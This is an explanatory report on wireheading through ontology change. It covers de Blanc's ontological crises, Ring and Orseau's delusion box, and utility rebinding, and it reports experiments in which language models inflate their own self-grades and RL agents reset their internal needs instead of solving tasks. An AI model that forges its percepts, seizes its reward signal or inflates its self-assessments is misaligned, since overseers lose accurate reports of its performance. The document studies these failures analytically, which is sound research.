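# Wireheading through ontology change: when an agent equates what it values with its own percepts

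## Goals, percepts and changing world models

Wireheading through ontology change is a way in which an artificial agent could lose its original goal while its understanding of the world improves. An agent's ontology is the set of things and rules that make up its model of the world. When an agent replaces a crude model with a better one, it has to work out what its goal refers to in the new model, and it may settle on its own sensor reading. It could then meet its goal by producing that reading, whatever happens in the world outside. The subject belongs to decision theory and the theory of agents, and researchers study it mostly through thought experiments and small formal models.

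### An agent, a camera and a diamond

Suppose an agent's only task is to keep a diamond on a pedestal. It can lock the door of the room, move a robot arm and turn a camera that points at the pedestal, and it stores its conclusions in memory. It has no other contact with the diamond. At each step, the agent acts, the room may change, and the camera delivers an image. Each image is a percept (many authors write "observation"), an item of input that the agent receives through its sensors.

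The agent cannot tell from a single image what is in the room, because the real stone and a good photograph of it taped over the lens produce the same picture. It therefore infers a world model, which is a set of possible states of the world together with rules that link those states to its actions and percepts. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) uses a simple form of such models, with a finite number of hidden states that the agent never observes directly. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state with a probability that depends on the action and the previous state, and it outputs a sensor symbol with a probability that depends only on the current state. For the diamond agent, "stone in place, lens clear" and "stone gone, photograph over the lens" are two hidden states with the same sensor symbol, so the agent can distinguish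 them only by using its history. If the camera showed a gloved hand coming toward the lens a minute ago, the model assigns more probability to the photograph.

Prediction alone does not pick an action. The agent also needs a utility function, written $U$, which assigns a number to each possible future. It then takes the action $a$ with the highest expected utility:

$$EU(a) = \sum_{f} P(f \mid h, a)\, U(f)$$

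Here $h$ is the history of actions and percepts so far, and $f$ runs over the futures that the model allows. The agent "values" the diamond in the sense that $U$ gives higher numbers to futures with the diamond on the pedestal, which does not imply that the agent feels anything.

The formula does not specify what a future consists of. If $f$ is a sequence of percepts, $U$ scores pictures, and the agent has an observation-based utility function. If $f$ is a sequence of states in the agent's world model, $U$ scores rooms, and the agent has a model-based utility function. Two agents could share the same model and probabilities and differ only in which kind of utility function they have. If both were able to tape a photograph over their cameras, only the observation-based agent would have a reason to do it.

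### What "the diamond" can refer to

*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, an essay on the kinds of goal an agent can have, divides goals more finely. It describes a loop in which the environment produces observations, an observation changes the agent's internal state, the internal state leads to an action, and the action changes the environment. A utility function can apply to any part of this loop. A paperclip maximizer scores states of the environment. A "virtual reality bot", which wants to build itself a perfect simulated environment, scores observations. A "happiness bot", which cares only about being happy, scores its own internal states.

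For the agent with the camera, "the diamond" could come to mean the stone on the pedestal, the camera signal that normally arrives when the stone is in view, or the agent's own record that a stone is there. Philosophers call the stone the distal object, meaning the outside thing a signal is about, and call the arriving signal proximal. A few incidents are enough to make the stone, the signal and the record stop matching.

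| Incident | Stone on the pedestal? | Diamond in the camera signal? | Record of a stone in memory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual happens | yes | yes | yes |
| A cloth falls over the lens | yes | no | yes |
| A thief takes the stone and leaves a photograph over the lens | no | yes | yes |
| The camera shows the theft, and the agent then writes "stone present" into its memory | no | no | yes |

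On an ordinary day all the columns of the table agree, and an agent that values the signal locks the door just as an agent that values the stone does. The essay points out that in many toy agents each state of the environment produces a distinct observation, so the agent could equally well be described as valuing the environment or the observation. The difference begins to matter once the agent can tamper with its camera or memory, because it can then bring about the lower rows of the table.

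De Blanc points out that an agent's builder cares about the changes the agent makes to the environment, and that any reward signal the agent processes is only a proxy for them. Much of the theory nevertheless starts from an agent that tries to maximize that signal. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined as a model of ideal rational action, considers every computer program that could be producing its percepts, which include a numerical reward, and drops the programs that do not fit its history. It gives a program of $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so that simpler explanations count for more, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. AIXI is uncomputable, but it gives theorists an exact definition to analyze.

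It is hard to change AIXI's goal from the reward to the diamond. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page on an online reference site that covers AI alignment at length, attributes this to AIXI's treatment of its programs as black boxes, where only the inputs and outputs have an agreed meaning. One of these programs may well contain a detailed simulation of the room, including the pedestal, but AIXI's definition gives no rule for finding the diamond in that simulation.

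### When the model changes

Observation-based goals have the advantage that they still apply when the agent's ontology changes, because, as de Blanc points out, the set of possible percept sequences stays the same. A camera delivers the same kinds of image whether the agent explains them by atoms, quantum fields or something nobody has thought of yet. A goal that refers to the states of a world model may become undefined when the agent replaces that model.

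His example is an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a set temperature. The goal is easy to specify because utility depends on temperature, which depends on how the atoms in the region move. The agent can therefore calculate the utility of any state of its model from the atoms in it. Then it adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are neither fundamental nor clearly bounded objects. The new model may contain no reference to atoms.

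The agent's utility function $U: O_0 \to \mathbb{R}$ assigns a number to each state of the old ontology $O_0$, but the agent now describes the world in states of a new ontology $O_1$. $U$ is undefined, not zero, on these new states. The agent can therefore predict the consequences of its actions better than before but cannot rank them. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, and he holds that the agent must resolve it before it can plan toward its goal. He proposes a map $\phi$ that translates the new states into old ones, so that the agent can apply its old utility function to them.

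Any remedy must specify what the old goal term refers to in the new model. This step is rebinding, a name taken from Arbital's phrase "utility rebinding". Arbital's example is a diamond maker that knows about atoms and then learns nuclear physics. The common-sense outcome is that the agent concludes a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons, and keeps making diamonds. Arbital offers no general formula that would produce this outcome and describes finding one as an open problem.

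Even in the easy case, an agent that values diamonds has to decide whether a diamond containing carbon-14 counts. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons. If the agent's old model didn't include neutrons, its goal didn't specify whether they matter. Learning exactly how the isotopes differ doesn't settle the question.

It is debatable how often an agent would face such a crisis. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems facing agents that are part of the world they act on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe that everything humans value seems to exist only in high-level models, such as those containing tables and chairs. Because human values do not attach to the lowest level, people keep them when physics changes underneath. For example, people did not stop valuing diamonds when they learned about quarks. This is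 a good reason to doubt that discovering a new particle would derail a sensibly built agent, but it protects a goal only against changes below the level at which the goal is stated. Demski and Garrabrant add in a footnote that they would like to have something to say about radical shifts at the high level.

Shifts of that sort can happen without new physics. On Arbital's account, a realistic agent would keep something like a map with several levels, thinking of wings when it does aerodynamics and of atoms when it does chemistry. A discovery about the most efficient way to represent diamonds would then be enough to unsettle a goal about diamonds, and according to Arbital, such discoveries should come well before any revolution in physics. The agent with the camera is also vulnerable at this higher level, because a stone, a camera and a memory are all everyday objects, and the agent can reconsider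 which of them its goal concerns without learning anything about quarks.

### Where the word "wireheading" comes from

The word "wireheading" goes back to experiments at McGill University in Montreal by the psychologist James Olds, then a postdoctoral researcher, and Peter Milner, then a graduate student. They published the result in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions of rat brain* (Olds and Milner, 1954). *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, reprints Olds's account of how the work began. An electrode meant for one part of a rat's midbrain landed in a different nerve pathway. The rat received a mild shock whenever it went to corner A of a large box, and it kept returning to that corner.

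Olds and his colleagues then kept the rat from food for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped runway with mash at the end of both arms. They gave the stimulus halfway down the right arm. The rat learned to go to that point and stop there, and it never went on to the food. Next they let rats turn on the current themselves by pressing a lever. After two to five minutes of learning, the first rat stimulated its brain about once every five seconds. When the experimenter cut the current after half an hour, the rat pressed the lever about seven more times and went to sleep.

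Later accounts have embellished the original experiments. Yampolskiy, in *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, writes that self-stimulation displaced the rat's interest in food and water and led to its early death. The Next Web's *AIs could become reward junkies — and experts are worried* (2021), a short history of wireheading, reports that no rats died in the original experiments, though a 1971 study did seem to show self-starvation. It credits the word "wirehead" to Larry Niven's 1969 story "Death by Ecstasy". It also notes that neuroscientists have since questioned whether the rats felt pleasure, since the current may have produced craving without enjoyment. The comparison with machines still largely holds, because it requires only a signal that drives behaviour.

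Researchers on artificial agents extended the term to a broader pattern. Yampolskiy defines wireheading as triggering a reward system directly instead of taking the actions in the world that the reward normally accompanies. Demski and Garrabrant give the standard case, in which AIXI's programmers press a button when AIXI does something they like. Because AIXI maximizes reward, it does better by seizing the button than by working out what the programmers want. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, finds a precise analogy between the rat's lever and the delusion box, Ring and Orseau's imaginary device that lets an agent rewrite its percepts before it receives them. In each case, the agent secures the signal or record that is meant to indicate success without succeeding. The diamond agent would do the same by taping the photograph over its lens,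 or by writing "stone present" into its memory when the pedestal is empty.

The rat stopped short of the mash because the current acted on it directly, and nothing in the experiment depended on what the rat took food to be. An agent with a world model could come to behave the same way by reaching a conclusion. Yampolskiy describes something close to this when he lists ontological crises among the routes to wireheading and suggests that a clever agent might change its ontology on purpose, in order to wirehead indirectly. But that agent is already seeking the reward and changes its ontology only to get it.

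It is harder to say what went wrong when an agent has no such motive and simply learns. Suppose the diamond agent's model grows to include its own camera, cable and memory. The agent can now see that every time it counted the diamond as present, a certain pattern had come down the cable. It has already accepted, correctly, that carbon is whatever has six protons in its nucleus. Now it has a second proposal of the same form, that the diamond is whatever produces this pattern, or is just the pattern. Accepting the pattern as the diamond would be a redirection, a rebinding that moves the goal term from an outside object to the agent's own signal or representation. Precise tests for wireheading require knowing when, if ever, an agent that learns more may conclude that what it valued was the signal.

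## Goals defined on observations and the delusion box

A reinforcement-learning agent's task is to collect reward, which arrives as a number inside each percept, so the agent has an observation-based utility function before it has learned anything about the world. In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau worked out what such an agent would do if it could rewrite its own percepts. They compared it with agents that seek a goal, correct predictions or knowledge. All their agents are ideal planners modelled on AIXI, so poor planning cannot explain any failure.

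### How the agents choose

The four agents share one decision rule. As in AIXI, each agent treats the computer programs that fit its history $h$ as candidates for the true environment. A prior $\rho$ gives each program a weight, and $\rho(h)$ is the total weight of the programs that fit $h$.

The utility function $u$ scores histories, and a horizon function $w(t,k)$ sets how much the utility at a future step $k$ counts when the agent decides at step $t$. The value of a history, and the value of taking action $a$ after it, are

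$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha), \qquad v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

where $|h|$ is the length of the history and $o$ runs over the possible next percepts. Each equation calls on the other. To value an action, the agent averages over the percepts that might follow it. To value the history that each percept would create, it adds the utility at that step to the value of the best next action. If locking the door leads to a percept worth 1 with probability 0.9 and to a percept worth 0 otherwise, and no later step counts, then locking the door has value 0.9. The agent takes the action with the highest value.

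Since a history contains only actions and percepts, the world outside affects the calculation only through the programs that predict the percepts.

### The box and the four agents

Ring and Orseau divide the environment into an inner environment and a delusion box. The inner environment produces a percept $o^e$, the box applies a function $d$ to it, and the agent receives $d(o^e)$. Each action the agent chooses consists of a program that defines $d$ and an ordinary action in the inner environment. Initially $d$ leaves every percept unchanged, but the diamond agent could replace it with a function that returns a picture of the stone whatever the camera records.

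An agent using the delusion box need not hold any false belief, despite the name. Its history includes the program it wrote for the box, so it can work out that the picture carries no information about the pedestal, but its utility function gives no weight to that fact.

The agents differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

| Agent | Utility of a history | Steps that count | What it does with the box |
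|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | the reward in the latest percept, from 0 to 1 | every step up to a fixed distance $m$ ahead, equally | sets its reward to 1 |
| Goal-seeking | 1 at the step when the percepts so far satisfy the goal (at most once), otherwise 0 | all future steps, each worth half the one before | supplies the percepts that satisfy the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if it predicted the latest percept, otherwise 0 | as for the reinforcement-learning agent | feeds itself a predictable sequence |
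| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$ | only the step at distance $m$ | does not use it consistently |

**Reinforcement learning.** In Statement 1, Ring and Orseau claim that the reinforcement-learning agent will use the box. The agent cannot be certain that a box exists, so let $P$ be the probability that it gives to one. Let $\bar r$ be the average reward per step that it expects without using the box. If it programs the box to return a reward of 1, it receives 1 per step whenever the box is real, so this plan is worth at least $P$ per step. If it leaves the box alone, it expects $\bar r$ when the box is real. When there is no box, the argument allows it the maximum reward of 1, which is generous. Leaving the box alone is therefore worth at most $P\bar r + (1-P)$. The agent must use the box once

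$$P > P\bar r + (1-P) \iff P(2-\bar r) > 1 \iff P > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

With $\bar r = 0.5$ the threshold is $2/3$. At $P = 0.7$, using the box is worth at least 0.70 per step, and leaving it alone is worth at most $0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65$. The agent may well switch earlier, since a world without a box would rarely give the maximum reward. An agent with a higher average reward needs more evidence before it switches, and at $\bar r = 0.9$ the threshold rises to about 0.91. The threshold stays below 1 for every $\bar r$ below 1, so a designer cannot remove the incentive to use the box by raising rewards unless the agent receives the maximum at every step.

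**Goal-seeking.** Suppose the designer of the diamond agent writes the goal as "five images in a row that show the stone on the pedestal". The stone is in a vault, and the agent would need ten steps to fetch it and collect the five images. With the box it needs only five steps, since it can produce the images itself. Ring and Orseau write $|o^+|$ for the length of the shortest string of percepts that satisfies the goal and $l$ for the number of steps without the box. Each step of delay halves the value of success, so using the box is worth at least $P \cdot 2^{-|o^+|}$ and leaving it alone is worth at most $2^{-l}$. The agent uses the box at the latest when

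$$P > 2^{|o^+| - l}.$$

For the diamond agent, the threshold is $2^{5-10} = 1/32$, so a probability of about 3% that the box exists is enough. The threshold is low because this agent's horizon function penalizes delay heavily, and it would be higher for a more patient agent. If the honest route were as short as the forged one, the threshold would be 1, and by this argument the agent would have no reason to cheat.

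A prediction-seeking agent that starts from the prior $\rho$ makes about $-\log \rho(q)$ errors before it has learned environment $q$, because every wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The environments that contain a delusion box together weigh more than the single true environment, so the agent needs fewer errors to become convinced that it has a box than to learn how the rest of the world works. If the box environments have a total weight of $2^{-10}$ and the true environment has weight $2^{-100}$, the agent needs about 10 errors to become convinced of the box and about 100 to learn the true environment. Once it believes in the box, it programs it to output a sequence that it can predict perfectly, and no longer receives percepts from the inner environment that might surprise it.

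The **knowledge-seeking** agent scores highest when $\rho(h)$ is as small as possible, that is, when its percepts have eliminated as many candidate programs as possible. Suppose it starts with three candidates. One has no box and weighs $1/2$. The other two have a box, weigh $1/4$ each, and disagree about what the camera would show. The agent programs the box to return a certain image and the image appears, which eliminates the candidate without a box and lowers $\rho(h)$ to $1/2$. Using the box again eliminates neither of the remaining candidates, because both predict the programmed image. One look through the unaltered camera eliminates one of them and lowers $\rho(h)$ to $1/4$.

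That is the reasoning behind Statement 4, that the optimal knowledge-seeker does not use the box consistently, though it may do so occasionally. If it stayed inside, it could not rule out any of the environments that contain the box, and it gains by telling them apart.

A goal defined on percepts does not always lead an agent to the delusion box. It does so when the agent can manufacture the percepts that score well, such as rewards or pictures of diamonds. A knowledge-seeking agent's utility is also a function of its history, but it learns nothing new from percepts it has written itself.

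Another weakness of this agent is that it values random noise. Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, point out that a percept can be improbable either because the agent is uncertain which environment it is in or because the environment is noisy. Ten tosses of a coin known to be fair produce a sequence with probability $1/1024$ and teach the agent nothing, yet a utility of $-\rho(h)$ rewards the agent for seeing them. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) says that a closely related agent is distracted by noise for the same reason. Orseau et al., in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, fixed this with an agent that seeks information about which environment it is in and does not treat noise as information.

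### How strong the result is

Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements" and the support for them "arguments", and they offer proofs only where they can. The derivations above are sound, but they depend on Ring and Orseau's assumption that the agent has already explored enough to make $P$ as high as the argument requires. An agent does not know in advance that part of its action programs a box.

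An agent like AIXI may never come to believe in the delusion box strongly enough to use it. Aslanides and colleagues report that AIXI does not in general explore enough to be asymptotically optimal, meaning that its performance need not approach that of the best policy even with unlimited time. It is therefore safest to read the first three statements as conditional on the agent forming that belief.

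Statement 4 has a different limitation: it concerns an agent that plans with full knowledge of the true environment. Ring and Orseau expect the learning version to behave similarly. Orseau partly addressed this limitation in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents* by proving that a knowledge-seeker is asymptotically optimal for a class of horizon functions. *AIXIjs* (2017), a review with a software demonstration, notes that the guarantee for this type of agent holds in deterministic environments but fails in general in stochastic ones.

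In the second half of the paper, the environment can read and overwrite the agent's code. AIXI's definition excludes this. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) explain in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that AIXI acts like someone playing a video game, whom nothing in the game can alter. Ring and Orseau consider a special case in which the environment can replace the agent only with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box's output to zero. The box gives a reward of 1 while the original code survives and 0 afterwards. The best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its code (Statement 6). Such an agent will stop exploring in some environments (Statement 5), for instance one that deletes the agent's program for a step whenever the agent tries a certain action. The extension to reinforcement-learning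 agents in general is a conjecture from this special case.

### Whose mistake it is

For the reinforcement-learning agent, "reward" means the number in the percept both before and after it finds the box. Ring and Orseau remark that from the agent's own perspective it is just doing its job. It wireheads only by the standard of its designer, who chose the number as a proxy for something else. Its ontology may have improved, since it had to learn that the box exists, but the improvement only helped it get what it already valued.

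The goal-seeking agent comes closer to redirection. Its designer had a goal about the diamond on the pedestal but wrote it as a function $g(o_1, \dots, o_t)$ of the percepts. This moved the goal from the diamond to the pictures before the agent had learned anything. An agent that started with a goal about the diamond, changed its world model and then decided that "the diamond" had always meant the pictures would end up with the same function. From then on, the threshold $2^{|o^+|-l}$ would apply to it as well.

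A designer who wrote the wrong $g$ can find the error by reading $g$. But if the agent did the rebinding, the original goal may contain no error, and the designer would have to examine how the agent carried the goal over into its new model.

The reinforcement-learning agent can overwrite the reward and let the rest of the percept through, so it still receives information about the world. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to replace the percepts themselves, so they lose that information. Ring and Orseau compare the reinforcement-learning agent to a drug user who can still reason, and they think the other two agents are more like human drug users.

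### Replacing the reward with a general utility function

One response is to replace the reward with a utility function that the designer chooses. Heinisch's 2012 forum post *Universal agents and utility functions* proposes this for AIXI. Her function assigns a value to a whole sequence of actions and percepts, and the reward system is the special case in which the function adds up the rewards. She considered the general version both harder to specify and safer, because the designer must know the function in advance. A commenter replied that the agent would still have only sensory data for distinguishing real utility from apparent utility.

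Alex Mennen made the same objection in *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*. A function over the whole history still takes as input only what the agent can see, so an agent with control of its input channel would arrange to see good things. The goal-seeking agent shows that he was right, because it uses the delusion box even though it receives no reward.

Daniel Dewey's "observation-utility maximizer" judges each plan by its own utility function, or by its best current estimate of that function. A reinforcement-learning agent instead predicts what number the reward device will output, and so has a reason to seize the device. Demski and Garrabrant observe that a reinforcement-learning agent will work against each attempt to keep it from wireheading, and that switching to Dewey's design removes the problem. The switch protects the device that computes utility, but not the percepts that go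 into the computation. If the function scores pictures of diamonds, forged pictures score as well as genuine ones. Ring and Orseau's goal-seeker already applies its own fixed function, but it still uses the delusion box.

The most general version so far is in Wyeth and Hutter's *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which defines AIXI for any continuous utility function over finite and infinite histories and proves that an optimal policy exists. Continuity means that two histories that agree for long enough must have nearly the same utility. Without it, there may be no optimal policy. In their example, an agent may press a button once, for an undiscounted reward of $1 - 1/t$ at step $t$. It should press at some point, but waiting one more step is always better, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter state that their framework covers the earlier proposals, including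 Orseau's knowledge-seekers.

It also has to assign a value to histories that stop. Some of the programs in AIXI's mixture predict only a finite number of percepts, and one can read the missing probability as the chance that the agent dies. In one example from the paper, a safe action gives a reward of 1 per step, while a risky one is equally likely to give a reward of 2 or to end the interaction with no reward. If the first step has weight $1/2$ and each later step has half the weight of the one before, always playing safe is worth 1 and always taking the risk is worth $2/3$. Wyeth and Hutter also suggest reading the missing probability as ignorance, with the agent evaluating each policy by the worst distribution compatible with what it knows. They concede that ignorance does not by itself justify such pessimism.

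None of this makes the utility function depend on the diamond itself. The function is still defined on histories of actions and percepts, and the theorems concern whether a best policy exists and how hard its value is to compute. A continuous function that rewards pictures of the diamond satisfies every condition, and it would give an agent with a delusion box a reason to use the box.

Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) addresses the delusion box by giving the agent a model-based utility function. But even a utility function defined on states can fail if the designer chooses it badly. Everitt and Hutter's *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives an example in which each state $s$ includes the distortion $d_s$ that the agent has applied to its own reward. The utility of a state is the distorted reward, $u(s) = d_s(u'(s))$, where $u'$ is the reward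 before distortion. This function expresses the reinforcement-learning agent's goal in terms of states, and it reaches its maximum in any state where the agent has fixed the reward at 1.

### Language models that grade themselves

Developers increasingly train language models with the models' own judgements of their output, which can give a model direct control over its reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, first posted in November 2025, studied when this control pays off. They separate the implemented reward, which depends on observations, from the intended reward, which depends on the hidden state of the world. They then make three assumptions:

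1. One action, $a_w$, manipulates the measurement and always yields the maximum expected reward of 1.
2. Every action that works on the task yields at most $r_{\text{task}}$, which is less than 1.
3. The action $a_w$ is available in every state.

With a discount factor $\gamma$, an agent that manipulates at every step collects $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total. An agent that works on the task for one step and then behaves as well as possible collects at most $r_{\text{task}} + \gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The difference is at least $1 - r_{\text{task}}$, which is positive, so manipulation is better however patient the agent is. This matches Ring and Orseau's first argument with $P$ set to 1, since an agent that is certain of the box gains $1 - \bar r$ per step by using it. The result depends almost entirely on the assumptions, so its practical relevance depends on whether a real training set-up satisfies them.

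Africa and Ting built a setup in which a model answers a prompt and then grades its answer between 0 and 1. In the Selfgrade condition, the grade is the reward. In the Honest condition, the model also grades itself, but the reward comes from an external score. In the Control condition, the model does not grade itself. Since Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts, a difference between them must come from the link between grade and reward.

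The experiments trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on classifying film reviews, single-digit arithmetic and one-sentence summaries of news articles. Each run lasted 500 rounds. The clearest result was for Llama on summaries, where reward rose to about 0.95 under Selfgrade while accuracy stayed near 0.05. In the Control condition both were about 0.20. Grade inflation, the average grade minus the average accuracy, reached about 0.92 on summaries and 0.20 on film reviews under Selfgrade. Under Honest it was still about 0.55 on summaries, but near zero or negative on the other two tasks.

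The 0.55 deserves some caution. For summaries, "accuracy" is a ROUGE score, which measures how many words a summary shares with a reference text, so a good summary in different words can score low. Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from comparing two different scales. The extra inflation under Selfgrade is harder to dismiss, because both conditions used the same measure.

Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic under Selfgrade while it inflated its grades. This is consistent with the lemma, because any answer earns the full reward if the model grades it 1, so the model has no incentive to answer either well or badly. Africa and Ting suggest that capable models may treat the task and the grade as separate sources of reward. They acknowledge that they tested only two small models and a very simple form of manipulation. They also warn that a more capable model might inflate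 its grades for indirect benefits, such as influencing a decision to deploy it, even when the grades do not affect its reward.

The meaning of the goal also stayed the same in this experiment. The reward was the grade from the first round onward, and training strengthened whatever produced a high grade. The models did not have to form a view about what the grade stood for.

A learning system that can tamper may also fail at its task even when the best policy would complete it. Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents in two small grid worlds a reward for reaching a goal and a further reward for reducing three internal "needs". If $D_t$ measures the total need at step $t$, the extra reward is $D_t - D_{t+1}$. Over an episode of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel and the extra rewards sum to $D_0 - D_T$, so no policy can collect more extra reward than the starting value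 of 0.75. Some agents also had an action that reset all their needs to zero.

In the first world, where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, agents with the reset action learned to solve the task in 2 of 80 runs, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In the second world, they learned to solve it in 0 of 20 runs with the reset action and 20 of 20 without it. Yet on each of 200 sampled layouts per world, Metoyer found a solution that earned more than 0.75. The best solutions used the reset once or twice and then went on to the goal. With a penalty of 0.1 for each press, agents learned to solve the task in every run of the first world.

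Ring and Orseau's arguments describe what an optimal agent does, so they cannot explain this failure. The trained policies stayed close to random, which suggests that the reset action stopped the agents from learning. Metoyer also attributes the failure to the learner. The layout calculations were done after the experiments and assume that the agent sees the whole grid, but the trained agents did not. Even so, low task performance alongside tampering is weak evidence that a system has found the optimal way to secure its signal.

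## How a better world model can equate the valued object with the signal

When the diamond agent replaces its world model, its goal needs a translation map $\phi$ from the new states to the old ones. De Blanc's procedure for finding $\phi$ relies heavily on the agent's predictions about its own percepts. It gives a sensible answer in the case he tested, but it can also lead an agent to count a picture of a diamond as a diamond, even though its new model correctly represents the picture as a picture.

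### What the old and new models share

A goal stated in percepts never causes an ontological crisis, because every model shares the same set of possible percept sequences. De Blanc still rejects such goals, because they put what the designer cares about into "an external system that the agent may seek to manipulate". For example, *Ontology identification* points out that an AIXI that wants pictures of diamonds would build a subagent to seize its webcam.

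De Blanc therefore keeps the goal on the states of the old model and looks for a map $\phi$ from the new states to the old ones. His first requirement is that $\phi$ depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how anyone labels their states. The models still need something in common, so de Blanc assumes that they share the same set of actions and the same set of sensor symbols. Percepts therefore help determine what the goal refers to, even though they no longer define it.

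### Fitting a translation

Each of his models has one transition matrix $T^x$ for each action $x$ and one sensor matrix $A$. A column of $T^x$ lists the probabilities of the next state, given the current state. A column of $A$ lists the probabilities of the sensor symbols in one state. The map $\phi$ is also a matrix, and each of its columns spreads one new state over the old states. The translated utility of a new state $s$ is then an average over the old ones:

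$$U'(s) = \sum_{o} \phi(o \mid s)\, U(o)$$

De Blanc wants $\phi$ to be as close as possible to an isomorphism, a perfect one-to-one match between the models. To measure closeness, he adds a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, which takes old states to new ones and need not be a true inverse. He then asks how well each model can simulate the other, an idea computer scientists call bisimulation. The agent translates a new state into the old model, uses the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translates the result back. This translated result should match the new model's prediction.

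He measures each mismatch by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution $p$ and an approximation $q$ it is

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ agree, and it grows without limit as $q$ gives less and less probability to something that $p$ makes likely. If a camera shows a stone 99% of the time and a translation predicts a stone 1% of the time, the divergence is $0.99 \ln 99 + 0.01 \ln \tfrac{1}{99} \approx 4.50$ nats. For two matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The agent then chooses $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ to make this total as small as possible:

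$$\sum_{x} D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1} T_0^x \phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_{x} D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\, T_1^x \phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

The sensor terms here follow the paper's text, where $A_0\phi$ should be close to $A_1$ and $A_1\phi^{-1}$ close to $A_0$. The printed formula instead has $\phi^{-1}A_0\phi$, which is undefined when the number of old states differs from the number of sensor symbols.

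In the forum discussion *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one reader asked why de Blanc used this divergence, since $D(p\,\|\,q)$ and $D(q\,\|\,p)$ generally differ. Another thought any specific algorithm for upgrading an ontology was premature, because so many hard philosophical problems come first. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies, but he hoped designers could eventually apply something like it to a whole family of ontologies before turning an agent on.

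### The corridor

De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. Intuitively, the agent should still go to the right end, though de Blanc allows that stopping one step short might be defensible.

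He ran a hill-climbing search ten times from random starting values and found several local optima. In the best one, $\phi$ sends each end of the new corridor to the matching end of the old one. It sends the new second cell to the old second cell and the new fourth cell to the old third, and splits the new middle cell almost evenly between the two inner cells of the old model, with probabilities 0.503 and 0.496. The translated utility is 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as intuition suggests.

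De Blanc observes that applying one map and then the other nearly recovers the starting point. This holds well for the ends but less well for the middle, where a cell in the new model that is mapped to the old model and back returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

The sensors mostly determine how $\phi$ maps the right end, because in both models only that cell produces the "right end" symbol. If $\phi$ put only half of the new right end's weight on the old one, the sensor term would rise by $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and if it put none there, the term would be infinite. So the method finds the valued place through the percept that the place produces, and the corridor has no second place that looks the same.

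### A picture in front of the camera

The following example is this report's own. It applies de Blanc's rule to the diamond agent, with simple numbers.

The old model has two states, "diamond" and "no diamond", with utilities 1 and 0. The camera delivers either a stone image or an empty image, and it is wrong 1% of the time. The new model has three states: a diamond in view, no diamond in view, and no diamond but a picture of one before the camera. The picture state produces a stone image 99% of the time. The only action is to wait, which changes nothing in either model. With the stone image in the top row, the sensor matrices are

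$$A_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.01 \\ 0.01 & 0.99 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.99 & 0.01 & 0.99 \\ 0.01 & 0.99 & 0.01 \end{pmatrix}$$

The agent maps the first two new states to the old states they resemble, but it has to choose where to map the third, the picture state. The redirecting translation maps it to "diamond", and the faithful one maps it to "no diamond".

The redirecting translation maps both the genuine stone and the picture to the old state "diamond". The old model predicts a stone image 99% of the time for "diamond", which is exactly what the picture state produces, so both sensor terms are zero. The penalty comes from translating back, because $\phi^{-1}$ has to divide "diamond" between the two new states. If it gives a fraction $a$ to the genuine stone and $1-a$ to the picture, a round trip returns each state to itself with those probabilities, and the penalty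 is $-\ln a - \ln(1-a)$. This is smallest at $a = 1/2$, where it equals $2\ln 2 \approx 1.39$ nats.

The faithful translation maps two new states to "no diamond", so the round trip again adds at least 1.39 nats. The old model also predicts an empty image 99% of the time for a state that shows a stone 99% of the time, which adds 4.50 nats and brings the total to at least 5.89. The remaining sensor term rises too, because "no diamond" now translates partly into a state that looks like a diamond. The lowest total the agent can reach is about 6.37.

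The rule therefore chooses the redirecting translation, and the picture gets a utility of 1. It would not choose to split the picture state evenly between the two old states, as the corridor agent split its middle cell, because the divergence would then be more than 2.8 nats. The asymmetry of the divergence does not affect the choice here. With squared differences instead, the redirecting translation still has the lower total, 1.0 compared with at least 2.9 for the faithful one.

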